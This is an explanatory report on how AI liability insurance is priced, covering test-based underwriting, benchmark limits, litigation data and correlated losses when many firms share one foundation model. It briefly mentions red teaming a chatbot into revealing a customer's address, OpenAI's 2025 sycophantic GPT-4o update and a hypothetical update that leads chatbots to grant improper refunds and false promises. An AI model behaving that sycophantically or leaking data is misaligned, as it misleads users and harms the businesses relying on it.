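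Many AI failures have cost far less than these limits. Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a report costing about A$440,000 after an AI model had invented citations and a legal quotation, as Laux and colleagues recount. Even a full refund would have only slightly exceeded the $250,000 deductible in the lawsuit above. An insurer might also refuse to treat a refund of Deloitte's own fee as the client's loss.

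Data breaches give a sense of what a more serious incident costs. AXA XL cites an average of $4.44 million per breach in 2025, and a July 2026 headline in Claims Journal put the average at a record $5 million. A $5 million breach would use up Armilla's whole per-model limit if the policy covered all of it. Much of the cost would not be covered, because it consists of the company's own losses, such as investigation expenses and lost sales. Still, the averages suggest that $5 million is not a large sum for a company with many customers.

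Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over its use of pirated books to train its Claude models. That is 60 times Armilla's aggregate limit and 300 times its per-model limit.

A higher limit would probably not have helped with a claim like this one, over how a developer obtained its training books. Laux and colleagues put the case in a separate category for legal and intellectual property disputes, in which the AI need not make any error while running. None of the six covers Armilla lists mentions copyright in training data. Claims Journal says specialist insurers such as Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks including intellectual property, but it does not say which insurer covers which risk. Armilla does list the disclosure of trade secrets, but this dispute probably would not count as one.

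Injury claims may also fall outside the six listed covers, since none mentions bodily injury. Laux and colleagues include a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenage boy had used extensively before his suicide.

The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, names very large possible losses as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. A limit lets insurers sell cover without knowing how big the worst claim could be, because they know the most they will pay. The customer keeps the rest of the risk. A company that feared a $100 million lawsuit over a single chatbot would need other policies to cover the amount above Armilla's limit.

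## How AI risk is assessed and priced

To set a premium, insurers estimate how much they are likely to pay in claims. For house fires or car crashes, they start with decades of past claims. Armilla has sold its liability policy only since April 2025, so it has to use other evidence.

### What Armilla examines

Armilla AI says it prices a policy from a technical evaluation of the AI system, the customer's governance documents, and its own records of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulation. For a retailer's chatbot, the evaluation would involve asking it questions and checking its answers. Armilla also uses red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, for example by talking the chatbot into revealing another shopper's address. The governance documents might show who approves changes to the chatbot and when it has to pass a customer to a person.

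Armilla's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*, a page for potential business partners, includes monitoring records, audits and conformity assessments, which check a system against a law or standard, among the evidence used to assess risk. Customers supply this evidence with help from firms that sell testing and governance tools. Armilla tells these firms that lower premiums for well-governed customers will help sell their tools. The firms therefore benefit when their customers' results look good, so the evidence is more reliable if Armilla repeats some of the tests itself. In January, Armilla said each policy included "independent AI system certification" but did not say who would carry it out.

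Armilla has not published how it uses its risk assessments to set prices, but it cites its experience of more than 500 evaluations. Besides TELUS, it quotes two customers: Accend, which needed an independent audit of its AI risk assessment to bid for a contract, and SkyHive, which says Armilla's certification made it more attractive to customers. These named customers are good evidence that Armilla evaluates real systems, but they account for only a handful of the 500 evaluations. Armilla gave the same total in January and late November 2026, so the figure may be out of date.

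Evaluations are most useful for pricing if somebody later checks how the systems performed. Armilla has not said whether it does this. Even if it followed 500 systems for a year, and one in 100 caused a serious claim, it would see only about five such claims, too few to show whether banks' systems are riskier than retailers'.

Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, has made the stronger claim that the company can price AI risk accurately without years of claims data. "We can project out the probability of that model failing," Ramakrishnan said in an interview reported in Thaler's *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims*. Ramakrishnan also said Armilla had "a ton of data" on how likely failures are and the losses that follow, but Thaler's article gives no figures. Later in 2025, Armilla's white paper *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* acknowledged an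 "absence of historical data" on AI failures, liabilities and claims.

The two statements are compatible if Armilla's data comes from tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed and reasonable case for using tests this way. Two products built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates, and an industry average would hide the difference. Tests also measure the system the customer is running now, whereas past claims come from older ones. Trout works for Armilla's rival AIUC, so he has an interest in the method's success. The argument supports using tests in place of claims data, but Armilla would need to compare its predictions with actual losses to show that its prices are accurate.

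### From errors to a premium

A simple estimate of a year's losses multiplies four numbers:

**Expected annual loss = number of uses × error rate × chance that an error becomes a claim × average claim cost**

Suppose the retailer's chatbot has one million conversations a year and gives a wrong answer in 5% of them, or 50,000. If one error in 10,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $40,000, the retailer can expect five claims and a loss of $200,000. If the error rate rises to 15%, the retailer can expect 15 claims and a loss of $600,000.

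The premium has to be higher than the expected loss. Suppose the insurers add 30% to the $200,000 expected loss for uncertainty, which brings it to $260,000. Commissions, claims handling, other expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, so the remaining 65% must equal $260,000. The premium is therefore $400,000. With an error rate of 15%, it would be $1.2 million.

How much a deductible lowers the premium depends on the size of the individual claims, so an underwriter cannot set the premium from the average claim cost alone. If the retailer bears the first $25,000 of each claim and all five claims cost $40,000 each, the insurers pay $75,000. If four claims cost $5,000 each and the fifth costs $180,000, the average is still $40,000, but the insurers pay $155,000. With the same additions for uncertainty and expenses, the premium would be $150,000 in the first case and $310,000 in the second.

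Trout and colleagues suggest a similar formula, with adjustments for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the chance that one failure will affect many policyholders. They want insurers to measure use directly, for example by counting the requests a company sends to its AI provider. Insurers more often use revenue or company size, which can make a firm with one rarely used AI tool look as risky as one that runs all its customer service on AI.

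Each number in the simple formula comes from a different kind of evidence:

| Number | Where an insurer might look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The customer's usage records | Use may grow quickly during the policy year |
| Error rate | Tests of the customer's system | The system or its inputs may change after the test |
| Chance that an error becomes a claim | Lawsuits, complaints and past claims | Nobody counts the errors that led to nothing |
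| Average claim cost | Settlements, and similar losses that did not involve AI | Many settlements are confidential, and the largest claims are rare |

Testing mainly helps estimate the error rate, which may not be the most uncertain of the four factors. If good tests put the chatbot's error rate between 4% and 6%, and one error in 10,000 leads to a claim, its expected loss is between $160,000 and $240,000. At a 5% error rate, the expected loss would be $1 million if one error in 2,000 led to a claim, and $40,000 if one in 50,000 did.

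Even with the right inputs, the number of claims would vary from year to year. If the retailer can expect five claims a year and each arises independently, it will face ten or more in about 3% of years. Insurers can absorb such years by selling many policies, provided the policyholders' bad years do not coincide, but selling more policies does not help if the insurer has underestimated the claim rate on all of them.

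### What 400 questions can establish

Suppose Armilla asks the chatbot 400 questions and it answers 380 correctly, a score of 95%. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary by chance from one set of 400 questions to another, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400, or about 1.1 percentage points. The chatbot's true accuracy is probably within two standard errors of its score, between about 93% and 97%. For the retailer, that range puts the expected loss between roughly $120,000 and $280,000.

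A test of this size can easily distinguish a chatbot that is 95% accurate from one that is 85% accurate, but it cannot reliably detect a fall from 95% to 94%. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 95% would score below 95% on more than four tests in ten, so a policy with a Model Metric should state how many questions a test must include. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

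These calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones shoppers ask and that each one provides new information. A set of 400 questions made by rewording 40 would provide much less information than 400 distinct questions.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. In the retailer's case, only one conversation in 200,000 leads to a claim. A test of 400 ordinary questions would have about a 0.2% chance of including such an error. An underwriter would need about 600,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

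Red teaming can find rare errors faster than ordinary tests because testers look for them on purpose. Trout and colleagues recommend using red teaming to estimate how bad a failure could be, and ordinary tests to estimate how often failures happen. If a tester persuades the chatbot to reveal a customer's address after 30 attempts, the insurers know that such a leak is possible, but not how many shoppers will try the same thing.

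### Two chatbots with the same score

Two chatbots could both be 95% accurate and create very different risks. One gives a wrong answer at random in 5% of conversations. The other is wrong only about refunds, but it is wrong every time they come up, which is in 5% of conversations. The second chatbot's errors are more likely to end in a class action because it gives every shopper who asks about refunds the same false promise.

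*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of difference by giving 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions were in 136 groups of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four for each question in a group.

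The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required every answer to be right. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made mostly repeatable errors. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times, so it got about 2% of questions wrong almost every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter, all-four measure came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

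An insurer should not use these percentages to calculate premiums, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, and most of the errors involved pictures, which a retailer's chatbot may never see. But their method would suit an underwriter. Asking the chatbot 100 questions four times each requires as many answers as asking 400 questions once. It covers fewer topics, but shows which errors the chatbot is likely to repeat.

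### When the test goes out of date

A chatbot's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the chatbot. Suppose it answers 97% of product questions and 77% of refund questions correctly. If refund questions make up 10% of an autumn test, it scores 95%. After Christmas, refund questions rise to 40%, and its accuracy falls to 89%. Its error rate has more than doubled, and more of the errors now involve money. The average test score alone would not have revealed this risk to the insurers, but separate scores for product and refund questions would have.

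The company that supplies the underlying model can also change it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired that model and was redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of the results. A retailer whose chatbot used the older model could have passed Armilla's test in July and been running a different model by November. The new model may be better, but the July test would not show that.

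A model's settings also affect its error rate. Many models let customers choose how much reasoning to use before answering, and less reasoning usually costs less. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its single-try error rate rose from 4.4% to 9.1%. If the retailer made the same change to save money and its errors doubled, its expected loss would also double under the formula above.

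Insurers can handle such changes by retesting. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating performance tests about every three months and doing a full audit each year. They also want AI providers to tell insurers which model version a customer is using and whether its safety filters are on. Armilla lists monitoring among its inputs, but does not seem to have said how often it retests a system after selling a policy, or whether a customer must report a new model.

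Simple accuracy scores are also a poor guide to performance on long tasks. A procurement agent might search a catalogue, compare prices, check stock and fill in an order form, each of which takes several steps. If it gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will complete the whole task correctly about 61% of the time. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure could be higher. Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions, but they cite earlier research that found reliability fell sharply as tasks became longer.

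The best way to price coverage for a procurement agent is to test it on complete orders. This takes more time and money than asking it questions, so an insurer may run fewer tests. With 40 orders and a score of 95%, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points, about three times as large as with 400 questions at the same score.

### Gallagher Re's doubts

In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, published a report arguing that current AI tests do not give underwriters what they need. It focused mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re found that top scores on some popular benchmarks had bunched near the maximum. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 98% on HumanEval,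 a programming test. If every applicant's model scores 98%, an underwriter cannot use the benchmark to justify charging one applicant more than another.

Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which can raise a score without making the model more reliable. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, said insurers cared about "how models fail, how often they fail", and whether many customers' systems might fail together (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

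The criticism applies less to Armilla's approach than to public benchmarks. Armilla says it tests the customer's own system with data chosen for the risks involved, and a retailer cannot train its chatbot on questions it has never seen. An underwriter could also use a stricter measure to distinguish models whose scores are crowded together. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, every model had at least a 98.5% chance of getting at least one answer right across a group of questions, but their scores for getting every answer right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

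Gallagher Re's recommendations resemble what Armilla says it does. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) recommends testing models with realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, and continuing to monitor them as they change. Gallagher Re also recommends testing whether a system makes the same decision in the same circumstances (decision stability). Good testing need not be very expensive for a large policy. One broad set of tests that Gallagher Re cites cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, though tests designed for a single customer would also require staff time.

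Gallagher Re also worried about models with restricted access. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated Mythos, but its published results concerned cyberattacks, and an insurer would also want to know how often a product built on the model makes costly mistakes.

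Pocock's statement is probably too strong. If a security company used a restricted model in its product, an insurer might be able to test it through the company's own access. But the insurer would have less to compare the product with and might add 60% for uncertainty instead of 30%, which is what Pocock means by insurers "loading for uncertainty". In the retailer's example, that would raise the premium from $400,000 to about $490,000 without any evidence that the product was riskier.

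### What lawsuits add

Lawsuits can help estimate the parts of the formula that tests do not measure: how often errors lead to claims and how much those claims cost. Armilla keeps a database of US AI cases and enforcement actions, which it used for its October 2025 white paper. The database records the kind of AI system, the industry, who sued, the legal argument and the outcome.

The white paper gives three totals: 189 matters since 2012, 200 cases in its quantitative analysis, and 197 in a closing note. Armilla may have counted at different dates or by different rules. The discrepancy is too small to affect the broad findings, but about 200 cases are not enough to support detailed pricing. Armilla links only 5% of them, or about ten cases, to hallucinations or misrepresentations, a category close to the chatbot errors its policy is meant to cover.

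Armilla describes a "sustained surge" in litigation after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Its chart of filings stops at 2024 because its data for 2025 was incomplete. The paper lists 14 new filings for 2025 so far, about the annual average since 2012. Other counts show a steep rise, so the database may have been missing recent cases.

Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurer Testudo, found that US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978%, or nearly elevenfold, from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) gives the starting year as 2012, but 2021 is more plausible, since few companies used generative AI in 2012. Use of generative AI also grew enormously over the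 same period, so the risk per conversation could have fallen while lawsuits rose.

A lawsuit also does not always lead to an insured loss. The defendant may win, have no insurance, have a policy that does not cover that type of claim, or settle for less than its deductible. One of Armilla's main examples is The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, but the six covers Armilla lists do not include copyright in training data. Another is an action against the investment adviser Global Predictions for misrepresenting what its AI could do, a type of claim that could arise even if the AI made no mistakes.

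Mobley v. Workday is more relevant. In 2023, a job applicant filed a discrimination suit against Workday, which supplies AI screening software to employers, and the court later allowed other applicants to join. A software vendor could plausibly use a policy like Armilla's to pay for defending such a claim. But Armilla's white paper gives no settlement or award that an underwriter could use as an average claim cost.

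Lawsuits also miss claims that companies settle before anyone goes to court, and Armilla acknowledges that courts are often judging systems put into use years earlier. Incident databases are faster, but Trout and colleagues say public ones rarely if ever give exact costs. They may also consist mostly of other kinds of loss. Gallagher reports that malicious actors caused the overwhelming majority of AI incidents with direct losses above $1 million, so most of those incidents would be a poor guide to the cost of a chatbot's accidental errors.

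### Testudo's one-hour quote

Testudo relies more heavily on lawsuits. Its software scans US litigation data to find where AI liability arises, and Reinsurance News reports that it also uses information on regulation and incidents. Lewin-Smith told Ross (2026) that Testudo could price a policy within an hour from "high-level factors" about the customer's business, how it uses AI and which company supplies the underlying model. Lloyd's underwriters support Testudo, and Atrium gives the policy limit as $9.25 million per insured.

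A quick quote is convenient but may miss differences between similar systems. Suppose two retailers use the same model for customer service. One has an error rate of 5% and an expected loss of $200,000, and the other has an error rate of 15% and an expected loss of $600,000. An insurer that could not tell them apart might charge both the average, $400,000, plus expenses. The first retailer could get a better price from an insurer that tested its chatbot. If it left, the original insurer would keep only the second retailer, whose expected loss is $200,000 more than the amount charged to cover it. Insurers call this adverse selection.

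Testing is less worthwhile for small policies. Under Armilla's 2024 warranty terms, an assessment costs $10,000 to $20,000, which a shop that would pay a $5,000 premium cannot justify. For that shop, a price based on lawsuits and a few questions may be the only practical one. Testudo's method may also better estimate which industries attract lawsuits, since testing the retailer's chatbot does not measure how likely its customers are to sue.

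Both companies use more than one kind of evidence. Armilla also has a litigation database, and Testudo also asks about the customer's AI. Freddie Scarratt, Gallagher Re's deputy head of insurance technology, asked at an event covered by The Royal Gazette whether underwriters should look at lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". For a large policy, underwriters would be wise to do both, because each method covers a different part of the formula.

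### No published claims record

No AI liability insurer appears to have published a claim it has paid, the premium on a particular policy, or its loss ratio (the share of premiums that goes to claims). The retailer's policy, with expected claims of $200,000 and a premium of $400,000, would have an expected loss ratio of 50%. If the actual ratio stayed at 120% for several years, the insurers would know they had charged too little.

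The website AgentInsured lists premiums of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for policies with $5 million limits, but calls this an "emerging market observation". It does not tie the range to Armilla, and the range is not a sound basis for a buyer's budget. Armilla labels the three example claims on its product page "illustrative".

AI claims appear to have led to disputes under other policies. Lewin-Smith told Insurance Times that Testudo's data showed insurers "in court for not paying out claims specific to AI". The article does not name the cases, and they would not show how a specialist AI policy performs.

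Private companies with new products normally disclose little. Trout and colleagues want American state regulators and Lloyd's to collect figures on AI insurance, possibly including the number of policies, total premiums and loss ratios. These figures would let outsiders begin to check whether specialist insurers are pricing AI risk well.

A first year without serious claims would be weak evidence that an insurer had estimated the risk correctly. Suppose it has sold 100 policies and believes each has a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year. If it is right and the claims are independent, the chance of no serious claims that year is 37%. If the true risk is 2%, the chance is still 13%.

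## When one model failure causes many claims at once

The 37% chance of a year without serious claims assumes that a claim against one customer doesn't make a claim against another more likely. That is close to true for warehouse fires. A fire in Toronto doesn't start one in Dallas, so an insurer covering thousands of warehouses can predict its total bill fairly well without knowing which ones will burn. "Traditional insurance relies on uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools," said Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, according to Reinsurance News.

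The risks of insuring companies that use AI are less independent than those of insuring warehouses, because many of these companies rely on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the enterprise market for foundation models. A retailer in Ohio and an unrelated lender in Ontario may use the same model for their chatbots, and a fault in that model could affect both on the same day.

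Each company may still have chosen sensibly. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every firm that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the firms then make their mistakes together.

### From one update to many claims

In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A hypothetical retail example shows how such an update could lead to insurance claims.

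Suppose an insurer has 100 customers and 60 of them use the same vendor's model. The vendor releases an update that makes the model more likely to go along with users. A retailer's chatbot used to refuse refunds after 30 days, but now it grants them when a shopper insists. A travel company's chatbot starts waiving change fees, and a lender's assistant tells weak applicants that they will probably get the loan. None of these companies changed anything, so none thinks to retest. The vendor reverses the update a week later, but by then the chatbots have made thousands of promises.

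Over the next year, customers sue several of the companies. Each company claims on its own policy, with its own deductible and limit. Armilla's limit of $5 million per model would cap what each policyholder could collect for one system, but not the total for all policyholders that share a foundation model. Armilla's trigger could also make the claims arrive together. If the update pushed many chatbots below their Model Metrics in the same week, it would meet the trigger condition in many policies at once.

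The insurers could try to recover their money from the vendor. But CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability to customers, and that OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance.

### A portfolio of 100 policies

Suppose each of the 100 policies has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million loss. The insurer can expect one loss a year, or $5 million, however the losses are related. What changes is how far a bad year can depart from that average. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance:

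**Variance = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]L²**

Here n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a loss on each, L is the size of the loss, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two policies. A correlation of 0 means the losses are unrelated, and 1 means they always happen together. The formula adds the variance of each policy, p(1 − p)L², and the extra variance from each pair. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 policies, so even a weak correlation within each pair adds a lot to the portfolio's variance.

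A correlation of 0.1 can arise in many ways. The table's middle row assumes that the vendor has a serious failure one year in 100, and that about 32 of the 100 customers suffer a loss that year. In the other 99 years, each customer has an independent chance of about 0.7% of suffering a loss. The third column gives the loss that the insurer would exceed in no more than one year in 200, the standard Lloyd's uses for capital.

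| Correlation | Standard deviation | 1-in-200-year loss | Price per policy before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | About $5 million | $20 million | $70,000 |
| 0.1 | About $16 million | About $160 million | About $210,000 |
| 1 (all fail together) | About $50 million | $500 million | $550,000 |

The prices assume that the insurer holds enough capital to pay the 1-in-200-year loss, and that its investors want a 10% annual return on it. Each premium includes $50,000 for the customer's expected loss. The rest covers the cost of capital, which rises from $20,000 to $500,000 per policy. Few companies would pay $550,000 a year for $5 million of cover that they expect to need once a century.

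Selling more policies reduces an insurer's risk relative to its expected loss much less when losses are correlated. If the insurer grew to 1,000 policies with independent losses, the standard deviation of its total loss would fall from about 100% of the expected loss to about 32%. With a correlation of 0.1, it would fall only from 328% to 316%.

A record without claims is weak evidence of low risk when policies are independent, and it would be even weaker if they were correlated. If all 100 policies failed together, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other, so it would have a 90% chance of going its first ten years without a claim.

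### Kalinich's thousand losses

Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. He said they could not absorb a failure at an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

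Whether that is right depends on the size of the thousand losses. At $5 million each, they would total $5 billion, and Trout and colleagues, who include Kalinich, think private insurers could pay for catastrophes in the low tens of billions, though with some strain. At $400 million each, they would total $400 billion, far beyond that range. The warning is also more persuasive when applied to specialist AI insurers than to the whole industry, because even $5 billion is more than 60 times the estimated $80 million of AI insurance premiums in 2025.

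Armilla gave a similar warning in a February 2026 report with the reinsurance broker Lockton Re (2026). Baiju Devani, Armilla's chief technology officer, said AI would eventually create systemic events. According to the report, which Si (2026) quotes at length in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, spreading customers across regions and industries does not offset their use of near-identical systems. Both companies would benefit if insurers paid more for expertise in AI risk, but the warning is more credible because Armilla is describing a weakness in its own kind of business.

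### Which AI risks pass the tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condense them into six and apply them to several AI risks. Hallucination and drift get the same marks, so they share a column here:

| Criterion | What it requires | Hallucination and drift | Foundation model concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
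| Randomness | The loss is accidental | Met | Met |
| Assessability | Insurers can estimate how likely and how costly it is | Met | Partly met |
| Independence | One customer's loss does not bring others with it | Met | Failed |
| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case has a ceiling | Met | Failed |
| Economic feasibility | Some premium suits both the insurer and the customer | Met | Failed |
| No intent or moral hazard | The customer does not cause the loss deliberately or grow careless because of the cover | Met | Met |

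"Foundation model concentration" here means that many companies depend on a few models. It fails on feasibility because, as the invented portfolio shows, customers will not accept a premium high enough to pay for the correlated loss. The mark for maximum loss is more debatable. Leung and colleagues reason that the total loss has no ceiling because the number of companies using a model keeps growing. That is true of the economy, but an insurer with 100 policies of $5 million each cannot lose more than $500 million on them, plus any defence costs it pays outside the limits. This may be why, in the text, they name only independence and feasibility as the binding problems.

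The marks for hallucination and drift look generous. Leung and colleagues base them on failures that happen separately at each company, and many will. But the vendor's update made 60 chatbots more likely to give false answers in the same week, and each resulting claim would look like an ordinary hallucination claim. Drift can also have a common cause. A recession could change who applies for loans at every insured lender within a few months, and the lenders' models might all start to misjudge applicants, even if no two lenders used the same model. An underwriter therefore has to consider an error's cause as well as its type.

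CSIS is more pessimistic. It uses a nine-criterion version of Berliner's list and cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, which means that customers know things about their risk that insurers do not. The two analyses are less opposed than they look, because the Geneva Association rated generative AI as a whole, while Leung and colleagues rated one danger at a time.

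### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An insurer could reduce its exposure by spreading customers across several vendors, if the vendors' models failed independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, so the three companies' models tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs may all contribute.

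Those correlations overstate what the models share. Two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much independent models would agree, and which models and questions to compare. In its tests, different choices led to drastically different conclusions.

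If every vendor's model always got the same 2% of refund questions wrong, an insurer could find this in testing and charge for a fairly steady flow of claims. An error that appears at many customers in the same year, or that lawyers learn to look for in the same year, is more dangerous. A correlation of 0.8 between forecasting errors does not measure that danger, so an insurer should not use it as ρ in the portfolio formula.

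### Why a shared model need not mean shared liability

Only some of the 60 companies with the overeager model would face large lawsuits, because the companies gave it different instructions, connected it to different data and made different contracts with their customers. Suppose 35 of them use it where a false promise could cost money. At 20 of those, an employee or a simple software rule checks each promise before it takes effect. Of the remaining 15, five settle the complaints cheaply and four face claims smaller than their deductibles. That leaves six serious claims, which would cost the insurers at most $30 million.

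This is a strong argument against planning for 100 simultaneous losses, but it does not justify treating customers' losses as independent. An insurer that assumed independence would have prepared for a 1-in-200-year loss of $20 million, which six claims would exceed.

Trout and colleagues give two more reasons for optimism. Each big vendor runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another vendor. Backups should work well when a model goes offline, because everybody notices, but they help less when its answers get slightly worse, because nothing prompts the retailer to switch.

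Specialists at Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, argued in 2025 that AI was not yet a "single point of failure", a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt a large share of businesses. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the risk-modelling firms CyberCube and Cyence agreed, because companies did not yet use AI widely enough or depend on it for enough of their revenue. Trout and colleagues report that enterprise spending on the most advanced AI more than tripled in 2025, so that assessment is now dated. The Guy Carpenter specialists were also discussing cyber losses, not liability for wrong answers.

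Claims can also rise together for reasons unrelated to a shared model. If an appeal court ruled that companies must honour whatever their chatbots promise, all 100 customers would become riskier to insure at once, whichever vendor they used. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Limits, vendor caps and exclusions

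The only measure Armilla has published for containing correlated losses is the limit on each policy. Chaucer, AXIS and Convex may use others that they haven't disclosed.

Limits are simple and work whatever the cause of the loss. If the hypothetical insurer cut its limit from $5 million to $1 million, its worst case would fall from $500 million to $100 million. Its customers would bear the difference, and the worst case would grow again as the insurer sold more policies.

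An insurer can also cap the number of policies that depend on one vendor. If it allowed 20 per vendor, a failure at one vendor could cost it no more than $100 million. But if its applicants resembled the market, about 80 of the 100 would use Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and it would have to turn away at least 20 of those. It would also need to know which model each product uses, including software the customer bought from someone else, and when the customer switches models. The Lockton Re and Armilla report says underwriters must assess concentration across their whole portfolio, so Armilla probably tracks this, but it has not published a cap.

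Of the ways an insurer can limit its exposure to widespread events, excluding them saves it the most money but leaves customers with the largest uninsured losses. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded those that could affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from failures in the underlying foundation model, including its hallucinations. Under such an exclusion, the retailer would lose much of the cover it wanted. It might also struggle to prove that a false promise came from its own settings rather than the vendor's model, which often requires detailed logs.

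Armilla advertises cover for hallucinations, so an exclusion this broad would contradict its marketing. The contract could still contain a narrower exclusion for a vendor outage or a failure that affects many policyholders.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Suppose reinsurers agree to pay the portfolio's losses between $50 million and $200 million, and charge $6 million a year. That is more than the $5 million the insurer expects to pay in claims, and it adds $60,000 to the cost of each policy. If all 100 customers failed together, the insurer would still have to pay $350 million itself. The reinsurers might also cover other AI insurers whose customers use the same model, in which case the risk of many claims at once has only moved to larger companies.

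The contract must also define an event. If reinsurers pay only the part of a single event's losses above $20 million, six claims of $5 million trigger a $10 million payment when the vendor's update counts as one event, and no payment when each company's chatbot counts separately. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest settling the question in AI policies in advance, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

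It is unclear what reinsurance backs Armilla's liability policy. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists the reinsurers Swiss Re and Greenlight Re among the backers of Armilla's products, but that list may include the backers of Armilla's warranty. Armilla's backers probably buy reinsurance, as large insurers normally do, but it might not pay for a wave of AI claims.

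Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $100 million and earn a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money. For a hurricane, the definition can use measured wind speed. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for AI. A bond that paid out after a 12-hour outage would have paid nothing for the overeager update, because the model never went offline. These bonds are also expensive because investors must set aside the full sum upfront. Trout and colleagues report that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

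### Industry pools and government backstops

In an industry pool, companies insure one another. Trout and colleagues propose one for the leading AI developers, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Members would have a reason to inspect each other's safety practices, because they would share the cost of an accident. A pool of companies that use AI, such as a group of hospitals, could pay for small, routine losses and buy reinsurance for large ones. But the pool would protect the hospitals poorly if they all ran the same model, because a failure in that model would leave them all needing money at the same time.

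Governments can pay for losses that would ruin private insurers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for correlated AI losses and introduce it in stages.

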